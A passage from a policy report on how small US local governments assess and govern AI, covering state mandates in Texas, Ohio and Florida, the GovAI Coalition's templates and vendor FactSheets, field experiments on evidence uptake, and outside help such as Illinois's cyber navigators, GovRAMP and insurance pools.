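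The definition excludes even more. A heightened-scrutiny system must be specifically intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision about someone's access to a government service. That seems to exclude both of the example town's high-risk products, the plate readers and the hiring software, because neither a traffic stop nor a job with the town is access to a service in any ordinary sense. The law also exempts systems that perform a preparatory task. Software that flags benefit applications would meet the definition more easily, but a Texas town of 4,000 is unlikely to run any, so it probably has nothing to review.

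The code of ethics matters more than the review for the town's plate readers because the code applies to all AI systems. DIR's November 2025 draft listed seven principles, including human oversight, fairness and redress, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use*. Governments would have to document how each system fits the principles, let affected people challenge outcomes, and be able to switch off a system that causes harm. Read literally, the documentation requirement would cover the town's minute-taking software as well as its cameras.

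DIR's board adopted the rules in February 2026. Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that, as of May, DIR expected state agencies to adopt ethics policies by August. Every agency had completed the state's technology review, which now includes questions about AI. The update had no comparable figure for local governments. DIR had published a template for the public notice, called "AI System Facts", and told governments they didn't need to return completed notices. It offers its own acceptable use policy as a model, and more than 1,000 people had joined its AI user group.

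Every state agency sent DIR a completed questionnaire, which DIR analysed. But a local government keeps its review on file and sends it only if DIR asks, and there is no sign that DIR has asked. It is a safe guess that fewer than one in ten small Texas governments had written a review by the end of 2026, partly because most have no system that meets the definition and partly because nobody would know if they had not.

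Texas instead made AI training a condition of some grants. House Bill 3512, also from 2025, added a yearly AI course to the security training. A local government must complete it to receive grants from the governor's criminal justice division, according to County Progress. By early May, DIR had certified 57 courses, rejected 21 and published a free one of its own. Police departments in small towns apply for those grants, so many more employees will probably take the AI course than will see a review. A course could teach an officer to check an alert before stopping a car, but the town wouldn't learn from it how often its alerts are wrong.

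### AI policies in schools

Ohio's 2025 budget act also gave every public school district until 1 July 2026 to adopt a policy on AI. The state education department had to write a model policy first, and districts can adopt it as their own. A district with 300 pupils can therefore comply with very little work, since its school board only has to pass the state's text at one meeting.

Compliance is probably high, because school boards adopt policies every month, often from templates that their association or a subscription service sends them, and the deadline fell within an ordinary budget year. But no statewide count seems to be available, and a count would show only how many boards had adopted a policy. Because Ohio requires its schools to have a use policy but not to carry out an assessment, a district could adopt the model policy and still use software that monitors pupils' accounts without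 anyone having checked how often it flags the wrong child.

Tennessee had already imposed a similar duty on its school boards in 2024. In 2025, Montana instead limited how state and local governments may use AI and required a person to review certain decisions that AI recommends. An office can comply with a ban or a review requirement without writing a report, which suits small governments that have no one to write one. But outsiders then have no record from which to tell whether the office complied.

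### Legal protection as a reward

Some legislators would rather reward governments for adopting standards than require it. Florida's legislature tried this twice for cybersecurity. Its first bill, passed in March 2024, would have limited the liability of local governments and companies that substantially complied with recognised standards, as The Capitolist's *Florida cybersecurity liability bill vetoed over data protection concerns* reports. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it because it could weaken data protection and leave people harmed by a breach with less recourse.

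The 2026 version would have given local governments more protection than it gave companies. Under Florida law, someone who sues a local government for negligence can normally collect at most $200,000, or $300,000 for a whole incident. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), the bill would have reduced these limits to zero for a security incident if the government had a policy that substantially complied with a recognised framework, a disaster recovery plan and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The government would have had to prove in court that it met these conditions, but failing to meet them could not have counted as evidence of negligence.

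The burden of proof makes this a better test than Florida's tick box, because a town that had only claimed to have a recovery plan would have to produce it in court. But nobody would check until after an attack. The reward is also modest. If a small town faced a one-in-fifty chance each year of a claim at the cap, the protection would be worth about $6,000 a year, or less if the town had insurance. That might pay for multi-factor authentication, but it would be unlikely to persuade a council that has never thought about security.

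The bill also barred local governments from holding their technology vendors to a higher security standard than they had adopted for themselves, unless another law required it. Small towns often buy software because the vendor can do what the town can't, so the rule is less fair than it sounds. A similar rule for AI would hurt clerks, because a town with no AI standards of its own could require almost nothing of the company selling it license plate readers.

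The Senate's judiciary committee approved the bill by nine votes to two, but it died in the appropriations committee on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, 2026). Its House companion died the same day, so no small government has changed its behaviour because of the bill. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a similar defence to businesses, but not to towns.

A state's promise of protection would also not cover some of the most likely lawsuits over AI. In 2009 San Francisco police stopped Denise Green at gunpoint after a plate reader misread her number and officers failed to check it against her car. She sued under federal civil rights law, which state liability limits don't restrict, and the city settled for $495,000. Requiring officers to compare the photograph with the car would have protected a town from that suit better than any state statute could.

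### Who should pay

Local officials object to mandates like these mainly because the state imposes them and the town has to supply the staff time and money. Even the sensible route would take more than half of the example town's spare staff hours and cost about $4,000 in legal fees. Associations of local governments make the same complaint about training, open records and election rules, and the small duties add up. Some states restrict such mandates. Florida's constitution, for example, limits laws that make counties and cities spend money unless the state funds them or two-thirds of each chamber approves.

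Legislatures tend to dismiss the objection. When Texas added AI training, the Legislative Budget Board assumed that existing resources could cover any costs. SB 1964 provides for advice and training materials for local governments, but no money.

Florida shows that a mandate can come with funds. The legislature provided $40 million for local security grants in the 2024–25 budget year, according to the Florida Digital Service's *Florida League of Cities Presentation* (2024). Special districts, sheriffs and other offices could apply too, so each would get little if they all did. In its first year the programme paid about $29 million for services whose market price the agency put at $330 million. Comparing with list prices tends to overstate savings, but a state buying for hundreds of towns clearly gets better terms than one town would. Cyber Florida's *Key Requirements & Resources for Cybersecurity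 Compliance* describes a state-backed centre where towns that lack expertise can get a specialist to help with the assessment.

Texas has about 1,200 cities and towns, and if it matches the national share, about 900 of them have fewer than 5,000 people. Giving each of those $4,000 for legal help with AI would cost $3.6 million, less than a tenth of one year of Florida's security grants. The actual cost would be lower, because many of those towns have no plate readers or hiring software.

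The objection has a good answer, at least for the riskier systems. No state makes a town buy plate readers. A town that chooses to photograph every passing car takes on the duty to find out how often it stops the wrong driver, just as a town that buys a fire engine takes on its maintenance. The assessment is part of the price, and a council that can't afford it can decline to buy. This argument is much weaker for features that arrive in updates to software the town already depends on. A fair mandate would probably apply in full to deliberate purchases and require only screening for the rest.

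### Federal moves against state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, putting some federal broadband money at risk, and asking advisers to draft a law overriding state rules. Under the order, the draft was not to override states' rules on their own buying and use of AI. Texas SB 1964, Ohio's school policy duty and Montana's limits fall within that exception or close to it.

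The exemption is only an instruction about what to propose, so Congress could write a broader law, and a phrase about state governments doesn't obviously include their towns. Courts would probably be reluctant to read a vague federal law as overriding a state's rules for its own towns. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal law protecting "any entity" that wanted to sell telephone service did not stop Missouri from forbidding its cities to do so. The Court reasoned that Congress would have to be very clear before federal law came between a state and its local governments.

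Small governments are more exposed to federal preemption through their vendors. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, required developers to give their customers the documentation needed for an impact assessment. If a federal law overrode state duties on developers, Texas could still order a clerk to assess the town's hiring software, but the company that made it could refuse to explain how it ranks people. Unless the contract required an explanation, the clerk would have to write the assessment without one.

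## Do evidence, templates and peer examples change what local governments do?

Most of the help that small governments get with AI is advice. Cities, universities and associations have published templates, guides and examples for anyone to copy, which is cheaper and less contentious than a state mandate. Researchers have tested this kind of help in field experiments, randomly choosing which governments receive information and comparing them with the rest. There seems to be no published trial on AI or cybersecurity in local government, so the best evidence comes from experiments with tax letters, city mailings and requests for emails.

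### A convention session in Brazil

The strongest evidence for advice is *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, the researchers offered mayors the results of policy evaluations. Mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones but didn't care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

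In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of the National Confederation of Municipalities. The session covered one practice, sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay, and the officials left with a short printed brief. Municipalities whose mayors learned about the letters were 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Columbia Business School, where Hjort works, describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the session. Together, the two figures imply that about 40% of these municipalities sent reminders, compared with about 30% that would have done so without the session.

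Most Brazilian municipalities have fewer than 20,000 residents, so the result isn't only about big cities. But a reminder letter is unusually easy to adopt. The tax office already has the names and addresses, someone else has written the text, and the municipality collects more money. An AI risk assessment takes longer, differs for every system and brings in no revenue. The closest equivalent in the example town would be a single instruction that a mayor could give the same week she returned from a convention, such as telling police officers to log false plate-reader alerts.

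### What American cities kept after their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether governments act on evidence they produced themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", an organisation that helps governments test small changes in wording or design. A typical trial might compare two versions of a letter. DellaVigna and colleagues later followed up with the 67 city departments involved to see whether they had kept using the new version.

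The cities had kept the new version in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73 trials. In some of the other trials the new version presumably did no better, so the cities were right to drop it. But the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which versions they kept. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) points out that they kept 25% of the versions whose measured effect was negative, nearly the same share as overall. Key features of the cities didn't predict much either.

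The best predictor of whether a city kept using what it had tested was whether the trial had changed a communication that the city was already sending. Cities tended to keep those changes and to drop communications created for the trial. DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation, since staff repeat last year's work, including any altered letter. They favour it over the yearly cost of printing and posting a new letter because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send.

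This result matters more for AI assessments than the Brazilian one. An assessment with its own form and date is like a new letter, and a town that completes one with a university's help may well never do another. Towns are more likely to keep answering a question added to a form they already use. San José takes this approach by reviewing every technology purchase. It starts with a quick risk analysis and requires an impact assessment only for medium- and high-risk proposals.

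A township has no technology purchasing review, but questions about AI could be added to things its board already does, such as voting on contracts, renewing its insurance and answering an auditor. The board could decline to vote on a license-plate-reader contract until the vendor has explained in writing how often the alerts are wrong. This wouldn't catch AI features added by software updates, though asking about them at each annual renewal would find some.

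The two studies observed different people, so the American cities' behaviour does not necessarily contradict the Brazilian mayors' interest in research. The Brazilian researchers spoke to mayors, who can order a new letter. In the American cities, the departments that ran the trials had to keep the practice going, whatever the mayor thought of the results. In a very small town, the mayor or clerk may both order a practice and keep it going, which should make a decision easier to carry out. But that person also has fewer routines to build the practice into, and it may end when they leave office.

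DellaVigna and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how much cities would follow the evidence. People who write guidance for local governments probably overestimate how much it will be followed, too.

### Telling counties what their neighbours did

Peer pressure may change what local governments do where evidence doesn't. Ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues tested peer pressure in *Transparency by Conformity*, using public-records requests in North Carolina. They first asked 40 of the state's 100 counties, chosen at random, for three months of emails from county managers and department heads. After 40 days, only eight had fully complied, according to NC SPIN's *Peer pressure produces good policy*.

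The researchers then sent the same request to the remaining 60 counties. For half of them, they added a note that other counties had already fulfilled it, naming several, including Polk, McDowell and Person. A hesitant official could see that colleagues elsewhere had released their emails, and could call one to ask how it went. Pacific Standard's *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent* describes the reasoning as "maybe we should too".

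An experiment with 30 counties in each group can detect only a large effect. If the group without the note had complied at the pilot's rate of 20%, six of its counties would have released the emails, and about 15 in the other group would have had to do so for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. The study's design is a good model for a larger trial, but its results are a weak basis for predicting how thousands of towns would respond.

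The law already required the counties to answer such requests, so the pilot's low response is another case of many governments not meeting a legal duty on time, although three months of emails is a lot to review. In a field experiment on city governments, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found that officials complied more often and replied sooner when a request formally invoked the freedom of information law.

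A league of towns could use the same method for AI by writing to its members with the names of five neighbouring towns that had listed their AI systems. It would first need five towns that had done so, just as the North Carolina researchers needed their pilot counties. The Dutch register supplies such names, but the United States has no comparable list of small governments that have examined their AI.

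### The GovAI Coalition

San José's GovAI Coalition is the main American attempt to spread AI practices among local governments by example. About 50 agencies joined its first meeting in the first week of November 2023. In March 2024 it published documents that any government could use, including non-members.

Large cities have a reason to share this work for free. Khaled Tawfik, San José's chief information officer, told the coalition's first summit that "one system that goes wrong can compromise our credibility nationwide", according to Government Technology's *In New AI Coalition, Government Thought Leaders Plan Ahead* (2024).

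The coalition's collection has since grown. Among other documents, it offers:

- an AI policy template, with a handbook on how to run the policy
- a vendor agreement, which adds terms on AI to a government's contract with a supplier
- the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions for a vendor about its product
- a plan for responding when an AI system goes wrong
- a maturity assessment based on NIST's AI RMF, in which a government rates its own progress
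- a form for assessing the impact of an individual system.

Only the last of these is an AI risk assessment. The maturity assessment covers the whole organisation, much as the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review did for security, so a town could score well without having looked closely at its plate readers.

The starter guide in the GovAI Coalition's slides (2025) asks a government to find people responsible for cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology, and a volunteer to become its "AI Expert". One person can hold several of these roles. In the example town, the clerk would probably hold all of them except the legal one.

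If small governments copy only one step from the guide, it should be deciding which uses of AI they will not accept, then asking each department, particularly public safety, whether it already uses AI in those ways. The coalition supplies a draft email to departments that a clerk could send in a few minutes, and the police chief's reply might be the town's first record of its AI use.

### How many members are small

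The coalition grew very quickly and then levelled off. It had over 850 agencies in August 2025 and over 900 that November. Government Technology still reported over 900 in April 2026, when San José's council voted to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 Packard Foundation grant is paying for the change, which was expected to take about nine months, according to ArcaMax.

The GovAI Coalition's slides don't divide members by size, but its web page *Join the Coalition* names over 600 of them. The list contains 38 places that call themselves something smaller than a city: 24 towns, eight townships, four villages and two boroughs. That count includes Gilbert, Arizona, a town with more than 250,000 residents, but it leaves out some tiny places that call themselves cities, as well as a cemetery district and a mosquito-control district in California.

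Going by the 2020 census, only about ten municipalities on the coalition's public member list have fewer than 5,000 residents. The smallest is probably Nederland, Colorado, with about 1,500. The Urbanist (2024) contrasted it with Los Angeles to illustrate the coalition's range. The country has some 14,000 municipalities under 5,000. About 300 members aren't on the public list, and even if all of them were municipalities that small, the coalition would have reached about 2% of the 14,000.

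Membership also requires only a registration form, so an agency may be a member because one employee signed up for the meetings, and its council may never have heard of the coalition.

### Which documents members use

According to figures in circulation, 77% of the coalition's members use its policy template and nearly half use its vendor agreement. These figures don't appear in the coalition's slides from November 2024, August 2025 or December 2025. They may have come from an "adoption check-in" on the agenda of the 2024 meeting, but they can't be relied on without a sample size or the wording of the question.

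The December 2025 slides that Tawfik presented to California's county association, *Automate the Boring, Elevate the Brilliant!* (CSAC, 2025), include a better-documented survey with 105 responses from members. It covers five resources: the FactSheet, the policy template and its manual, the vendor agreement, the incident response plan and the use-case guides. The shares of respondents' agencies that had used them were 90%, 64%, 61%, 54% and 41%. None of these is 77%, so the older figure must come from elsewhere. The vendor agreement's share must be one of the five, so it is at least 41%, which is compatible with "nearly half".

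If each response came from a different agency, the 105 responses cover less than 12% of the membership, and the members who answer a survey about templates are presumably the ones who use them. About 95 respondents would have used the most popular resource, which is about a tenth of the coalition if no other members used it. The true share is surely higher than that, but at most 90%. "Used" could also mean anything from adopting a policy at a council meeting to reading the template once.

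In November 2024, when it had over 500 agencies, the GovAI Coalition (2024) marked as complete its modest earlier goal to have 100 agencies adopt "some part" of its templates.

### Asking vendors, and what they answered

FactSheets are easier to count than policies, because vendors submit them to the coalition for its public registry.

| Date | Agencies in the coalition | FactSheets submitted |
|---|---|---|
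| November 2023 | About 50 | Not yet published |
| November 2024 | Over 500 | 37 |
| August 2025 | Over 850 | Over 50 |
| November–December 2025 | Over 900 | Over 40 |

The coalition had hoped for 100 FactSheets within a year. The apparent fall in late 2025 may only be rounding or the removal of old entries, but the total clearly wasn't growing with the membership. This was the case even though the coalition told vendors that submitting a FactSheet would get their product noticed by 900 governments.

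By contrast, according to the December 2025 slides, over 500 agencies ask vendors for the FactSheet. That is about 55% of the membership, which is close to two of the percentages in the survey of 105, so the figure may be an extrapolation from the survey to all members.

Comparing 500 requests with 40 or 50 submissions is slightly unfair, because one FactSheet for a widely sold product could serve thousands of towns, and a vendor can send its answers directly to a customer without putting them in the registry. Still, a clerk who looks up the example town's six products probably wouldn't find any of them there.

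The FactSheets that exist are also of limited use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each one on the Center for Democracy and Technology's three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 FactSheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, often for a phrase that would fit almost any product, such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet".

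A town most needs to know how well a product performs, but 21 of the 39 gave no performance results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number that nobody could check, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. Some answered the performance question with a marketing figure, such as the time the product saves on writing reports.

The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders, which makes their unflattering results more believable. They attribute the poor answers to practical obstacles rather than bad faith. Vendors told them that anything sent to a government could become public through a records request and reach a competitor. Many vendors also build on models from companies such as OpenAI and don't know what data those models were trained on. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, so each government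 has to judge the answers for itself.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and following up on vague answers. San José's privacy staff can do that, but a clerk with two spare hours a week will manage it for only one or two products and may not recognize vague answers. The study's interviews don't show how such a clerk would cope, because nine of the ten government employees worked for places with at least 95,000 people. The tenth, a finance specialist in a city of more than 20,000, wasn't interested in how the AI worked and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

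A FactSheet would therefore probably not contain the share of plate reader alerts that are false, but the officers' own log would. A small government is better off collecting that one useful number from its own staff than waiting for 23 answers from a vendor.

### Leagues, universities and regional councils

Few clerks in small towns will attend a coalition committee, but many read emails from their state's municipal league. The leagues answer small governments' legal questions, sell them insurance or train their new officials, so they can cover AI through services their members already use.

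Several local government associations and regional councils belong to the GovAI Coalition, including the Municipal Association of South Carolina, the Texas Association of Counties and regional councils in Georgia, North Carolina, Massachusetts and Arizona. So do several insurance and risk pools for public bodies, most of them Californian. *Lessons Learned from the GovAI Coalition*, a training session from PERMA, a risk pool for public employers, shows how the coalition's tools can reach staff outside it. ICMA has also publicised the coalition to city managers.

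Universities mostly write for people who are about to buy AI. The University of Pittsburgh's institute Pitt Cyber describes its procurement guide as a "first step" for readers who haven't yet considered changing how their government buys AI. The guide explains the risks and gives examples of how other local governments responded to them. San José State University and the city of San José created a course in which staff with no experience build their own AI assistants. Such courses are probably more popular than guides to risk, because officials in small governments mostly ask for help with using AI.

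Nearly all the evidence of uptake is attendance figures, such as the 450 people who attended the Ohio health districts' online sessions. These organisations don't seem to publish how many governments adopted a policy after reading a guide, let alone how many assessed an AI system.

Washington State allows a rough check. Its Municipal Research and Services Center, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments on law and policy, is a member of the coalition, and 35 of the state's 281 cities and towns (12%) are too. In Texas, the association of counties and the state IT department are members, and about 3% of cities and towns (31 of some 1,200) are.

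The research center may explain part of the difference, but Washington also has a large technology industry, and Bellevue has a seat on the coalition's board. Of the 35 Washington members, only La Center has fewer than 5,000 residents, although roughly half of the state's municipalities are that small. Good statewide advice evidently hasn't brought many of the smallest places into the coalition, though some may be using it without joining.

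### Policies first, assessments rarely

The coalition's account of its members' achievements in August 2025 lists AI policies based on its templates, more than 100 shared contracts and more than 50 descriptions of AI uses. It gives no number for completed impact assessments, although the coalition has a form for them. The coalition's starter guide has seven steps, the last of which is to upload the government's new policy for others to read. A government could follow all seven without assessing a system, unless it found one when it questioned its departments.

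This is partly the coalition's choice and partly unavoidable, because a town can copy another town's policy but has to do its own assessment. Templates should therefore increase the number of policies much faster than the number of assessments, and the limited evidence is consistent with this.

The national effect is small for now. The coalition's 900 agencies equal about 1% of the country's local governments, and some of them are state or federal bodies. If its advice worked as well as the Brazilian session and raised the share of members that assess their AI by 10 percentage points, that would add about 90 governments, most of them large. Non-members that copy the templates would add more, but they would mostly be copying policies rather than assessments.

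Advice could work better if it asked for something simpler and reached more governments. State leagues and insurance pools already write to thousands of small governments every year, often on a fixed date and with a form to return. One of them could add a single question asking whether any department uses AI to make or recommend decisions about people. This would change an existing communication, and American cities tended to keep changes of that kind. The league or pool could also send the question to a random half of its members and check a year later whether it made any difference.

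## Can someone else do the assessment for them?

Even with templates and guides, the clerk still has to do the assessment. A state specialist, a student team, a purchasing group or an AI model might do part of it. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where small governments already get this kind of help. No state seems to have sent staff to assess its towns' AI yet.

### What an outsider can find out

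An assessment combines facts about the product, which are the same for every buyer, with facts about the place. For plate readers, the product facts include how the company tested its cameras, where the images go and who else can search them. The local facts include which roads the cameras cover, who checks an alert before a stop, and how a driver can complain about a mistaken one.

Some of the most important numbers depend on both the tool and where it is used. In the earlier example, cameras that misread 1% of plates produced one false alert and two correct ones a week, so a third of the alerts were false. If the same cameras stood on a highway where 20 wanted cars passed each week, one false alert would be about 5% of the total. A laboratory could certify the 1% misread rate, but the town would need its officers' log to find out what share of its alerts are false. *Procuring Public-Sector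 AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of software that finds potholes in street video, which might work on newly paved roads but fail in other neighbourhoods.

Towns currently collect the product facts separately. In the worked example, finding the contracts and reaching the vendors took 18 of the 24 screening hours. If 500 towns use the same product, they could spend up to 1,500 hours asking the same company much the same questions, while one outsider could ask once and publish the answers. Someone has to talk to the police chief to get the local facts, but that person doesn't need to work for the town.

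### Specialists who visit

After Russian hackers got into Illinois's voter registration system in 2016, the state set up a Cyber Navigator Program. Its security specialists, called navigators, visit the 108 local offices that run elections, assess their risks and recommend changes. Eight navigators work in pairs across four regions under a lead navigator, so each pair looks after 27 offices. The four smallest counties have fewer than 5,000 residents each, according to Adam Ford, the state's chief information security officer.

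In an application for a federal award, the Illinois State Board of Elections said that all 108 offices had joined and had a risk assessment. An award application isn't a neutral source, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facing Foreign Election Foes, States Hire Cyber Navigators* (2021) also reports that every county took part and met its navigator monthly. None of the other voluntary schemes covered so far reached every small body it was open to.

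The board calls the programme "100% volunteer based", but offices that joined could get a grant of at least $10,000, and state law bars the board from giving federal election money to offices that don't take part, according to FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 10. Elections § 5/1A-55. Cyber security efforts*. Some offices still didn't join until the board's staff had visited county boards and conventions to persuade them. The grant worked much like the one for disaster plans, except that a navigator did the assessment. Offices also had to join a state-run network, sign up for security alerts, share information about incidents and have at least one person take security training each year.

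Each office also used its results to decide what to buy with the grant, and programme staff reviewed the spending requests. The offices bought firewalls, off-site backups and newer operating systems. The board credits these upgrades with catching hundreds of attacks, though no independent evaluation seems to have tested that claim.

WJBC (2020) reported that Illinois had about $14 million in federal and state money for election security, or roughly $130,000 per office. That money also paid for equipment and network connections, so the per-office figure overstates the cost of the visits. Virginia's State Police quoted $194,000 a year for one IT specialist. At that rate, nine navigators would cost about $1.75 million a year, or $16,000 per office.

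AI assessments should cost less because a town wouldn't need a monthly meeting. A specialist who spent 40 hours, including travel, on a town's two high-risk systems could cover about 40 towns a year at roughly $4,900 each. The example town would pay its attorney $4,000 for part of the same work. If a quarter of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities had such systems, the state would need 16 specialists and about $3.1 million a year.

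Illinois now pays its navigators from state funds and is extending the programme to other local governments, according to the Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Navigator Program*. Illinois has nearly 7,000 local governments, and serving them all at the original ratio would take more than 500 navigators, so the state will have to visit less often or choose which governments to visit.

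Minnesota has navigators too, but they mainly connect local governments with security services, and a town starts by filling in a short survey. The state's IT agency, MNIT, counted more than 500 local government partners in 2025, about one in six of Minnesota's roughly 3,000 counties, cities, townships and school districts. Minnesota is probably a better guide than Illinois to how many local governments sign up when a state offers help to all of them and waits for them to ask. The federal government also reviews local security on request, when it has staff available. StateTech (2025) reported that nearly 200 state and local bodies had received such a review.

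University cybersecurity clinics send supervised students to help organisations. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports that 56 clinics, mostly American, supported 713 organisations in 2025 with risk assessments, policies and training. Nearly half were in critical sectors, which include hospitals, utilities, schools and local governments. Even if all of these were American local governments, the clinics would have reached about 0.4% of the country's local governments.

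The clinics have received more than $25 million in funding, and the Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) counts over 900 organisations helped in five years, or about $28,000 per organisation. StateScoop reported that a guidebook from the University of California, Berkeley, values a clinic at up to $150,000 a year, or about $12,000 for each of the 13 organisations an average clinic serves. The clinics therefore look expensive as a way of assessing towns, but the money also trained 3,700 students, which is half their purpose.

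A clinic would suit the plate readers well because students could analyse two or three months of alerts in a semester. But the following year, a new team would have to learn about the town from scratch.

### Assisted forms and services that the state buys

Small governments in Florida can get an expert's help filling out a form instead of a visit. Cyber Florida, the state-backed centre, offers a free risk assessment with 106 questions based on the NIST framework and 48 about ransomware. At the pace that DHS assumed for the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, the 154 questions would take just under three hours. The clerk still has to know about the offer, ask for the expert and supply the answers, so the assessment itself requires more work from a small office than a navigator's does.

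States can also buy services for every locality at once. Florida's digital agency supplies local governments with security products and services, and in March 2026 the legislature passed a bill to write this existing programme into law. According to the Florida Association of Counties' *HB 1085* (2026), the bill gave preference to poorer counties and let other local governments buy from the same contracts without a grant. Conduit Street's *Florida Moves to Formalize State Cyber Support for Local Govs* (2026) reported in April that the bill had gone to the governor, but *HB 1085* describes what the bill "would have created", so it may not have become law.

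Services of this kind are mostly software and monitoring, and a state could add AI assessments to the same contracts. But localities have to sign up, and only about 11% seem to have done so in states that paid for their MS-ISAC membership. A state that bought assessments would also need someone to call localities and ask them to sign up.

### Certifying a product once

GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly named StateRAMP, checks the security of cloud software so that each government doesn't have to. According to GovRAMP's *Program Participants*, most of its statuses require an independent firm to compare the product with a catalogue of NIST security controls, but GovRAMP's own staff check products for the entry-level "Core" status. Vendors pay for the assessment, and governments use the results for free.

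Few small governments have joined GovRAMP. Its *Participating Government Organizations* lists 73 bodies and marks 18 as local, including Boston and a New York City department. Some are only exploring the idea. The smallest municipality listed is probably Glenwood Springs, Colorado, with about 10,000 people. The list also includes four school districts in southwest Arkansas that joined in 2024, the same year as the region's education cooperative. The cooperative probably brought them in, which suggests that small bodies join when an organisation they already rely on does the work.

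A town can use GovRAMP's product list without joining. The clerk in the example town could look up the office suite in a few minutes. Google Workspace, for instance, has been authorised at the "high" security level since February 2023. But Google added most of its generative AI features after that date, and the authorisation concerns security. A clerk could easily think "Authorized" means that someone has checked the built-in assistant for mistakes.

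GovRAMP has begun to collect information about AI. On 24 July 2026 it published its *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), a 37-item form for vendors. Six items identify the product and the contact person. The other 31 cover what the AI does, how it uses customers' data, whether an administrator can switch it off, what records it keeps, and known risks. The form has no question about how often the product is wrong or whether the vendor tested it for bias. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet includes questions about performance, but most vendors that filled it in gave no results.

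The form covers much of what a clerk needs to screen an office tool. If a vendor reports that it doesn't train on customers' data and that the town can turn the AI off, the clerk can probably stop there. But nobody verifies the answers, and GovRAMP describes the form as a starting point for a government's own checks. When GovRAMP set out its plans for 2026, an AI standard based on NIST guidance was still to come.

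The companion guide, GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), leaves local questions to the buyer, such as which controls the agency must operate itself. It recommends naming an AI lead and supporting that person with security, privacy, legal and procurement staff. In a three-person town office, the clerk would fill all of these roles except legal, which would go to an attorney paid by the hour.

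Small towns could still benefit from what larger buyers require. Georgia has applied security requirements based on GovRAMP to new state cloud contracts since 1 October 2026, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *GovRAMP Adoption*. Utah's chief information officer has seen vendors' security documents improve since the state's requirements began in 2025, though this account comes from GovRAMP's publicity. The same vendors sell to towns and can send them the same documents.

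### AI that bypasses purchasing

A check on purchases catches only what a government buys through the normal process. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and concluded that most of the cities' AI came in by other routes. Employees used free tools, bought cheap subscriptions with a city purchasing card, accepted donations, or joined a contract that another government had negotiated. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Vendors also added AI to software already under contract.

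Even the "small" cities in the study could have nearly 200,000 residents, and the researchers found them through professional contacts, so we can learn little about townships from the sample. A township may be better at noticing AI tools, because a board that approves every bill will see a $20 subscription, though it won't see a free account.

Three of the seven cities set up an AI review outside the purchasing process to catch such tools. In one city that Eslami and colleagues describe, employees submit a request before using any AI for work, and the city keeps a list of approved tools that need no further review. A state or municipal league could publish a list like that for hundreds of towns, which would cover most of the example town's four office tools. A navigator who visits the office can also ask staff what they have open on their screens and so find tools that a purchasing check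 would miss.

Sharing another government's contract, known as "piggybacking", is the most interesting of these routes. A small town that piggybacks often accepts the original terms without renegotiating, so it skips the review. But if the first government had assessed the product and written protections into the contract, every town that joined would get those protections without extra work. According to the National Cybersecurity Center's press release *Colorado Agencies Gain Expanded Access to NCC's Operational Impact Assessment Through SIPA* (2026), a Colorado authority already offers governments in the state contracts it has negotiated in advance with vetted technology suppliers. There seems to be no published evidence on whether such contracts include AI reviews or change how towns use the products.

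A large group of buyers would also have more bargaining power. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that refused to disclose accuracy for different groups of people, kept cities from opting out of new AI features, or wouldn't share data collected on residents. One contract allowed a city only five telephone calls for support. If cities of half a million people struggle with vendors, a town of 4,000 is unlikely to succeed alone. A contract covering 300 towns could make disclosing this information a condition of sale.

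### The insurer's form

Insurers ask questions about a town's systems, but the town has to answer them itself. It has more reason to answer accurately than it does on a state attestation form like Florida's, because a wrong answer to an insurer can lose the town its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of an Illinois manufacturer that had wrongly stated it used multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

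An insurance pool that covers police liability could ask each member whether it uses plate readers and whether officers must confirm an alert before stopping a car. These questions would take a clerk a few minutes to answer and could prompt a written rule. Pools also have staff who advise members on reducing claims and could help with the answers. No pool seems to require an AI assessment yet, probably because pools have received few AI claims. Pools are also interested only in uses that lead to claims. A job applicant whom software ranked last will rarely find out, let alone sue, so an insurer could overlook the hiring software for years.

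### Letting AI write the draft

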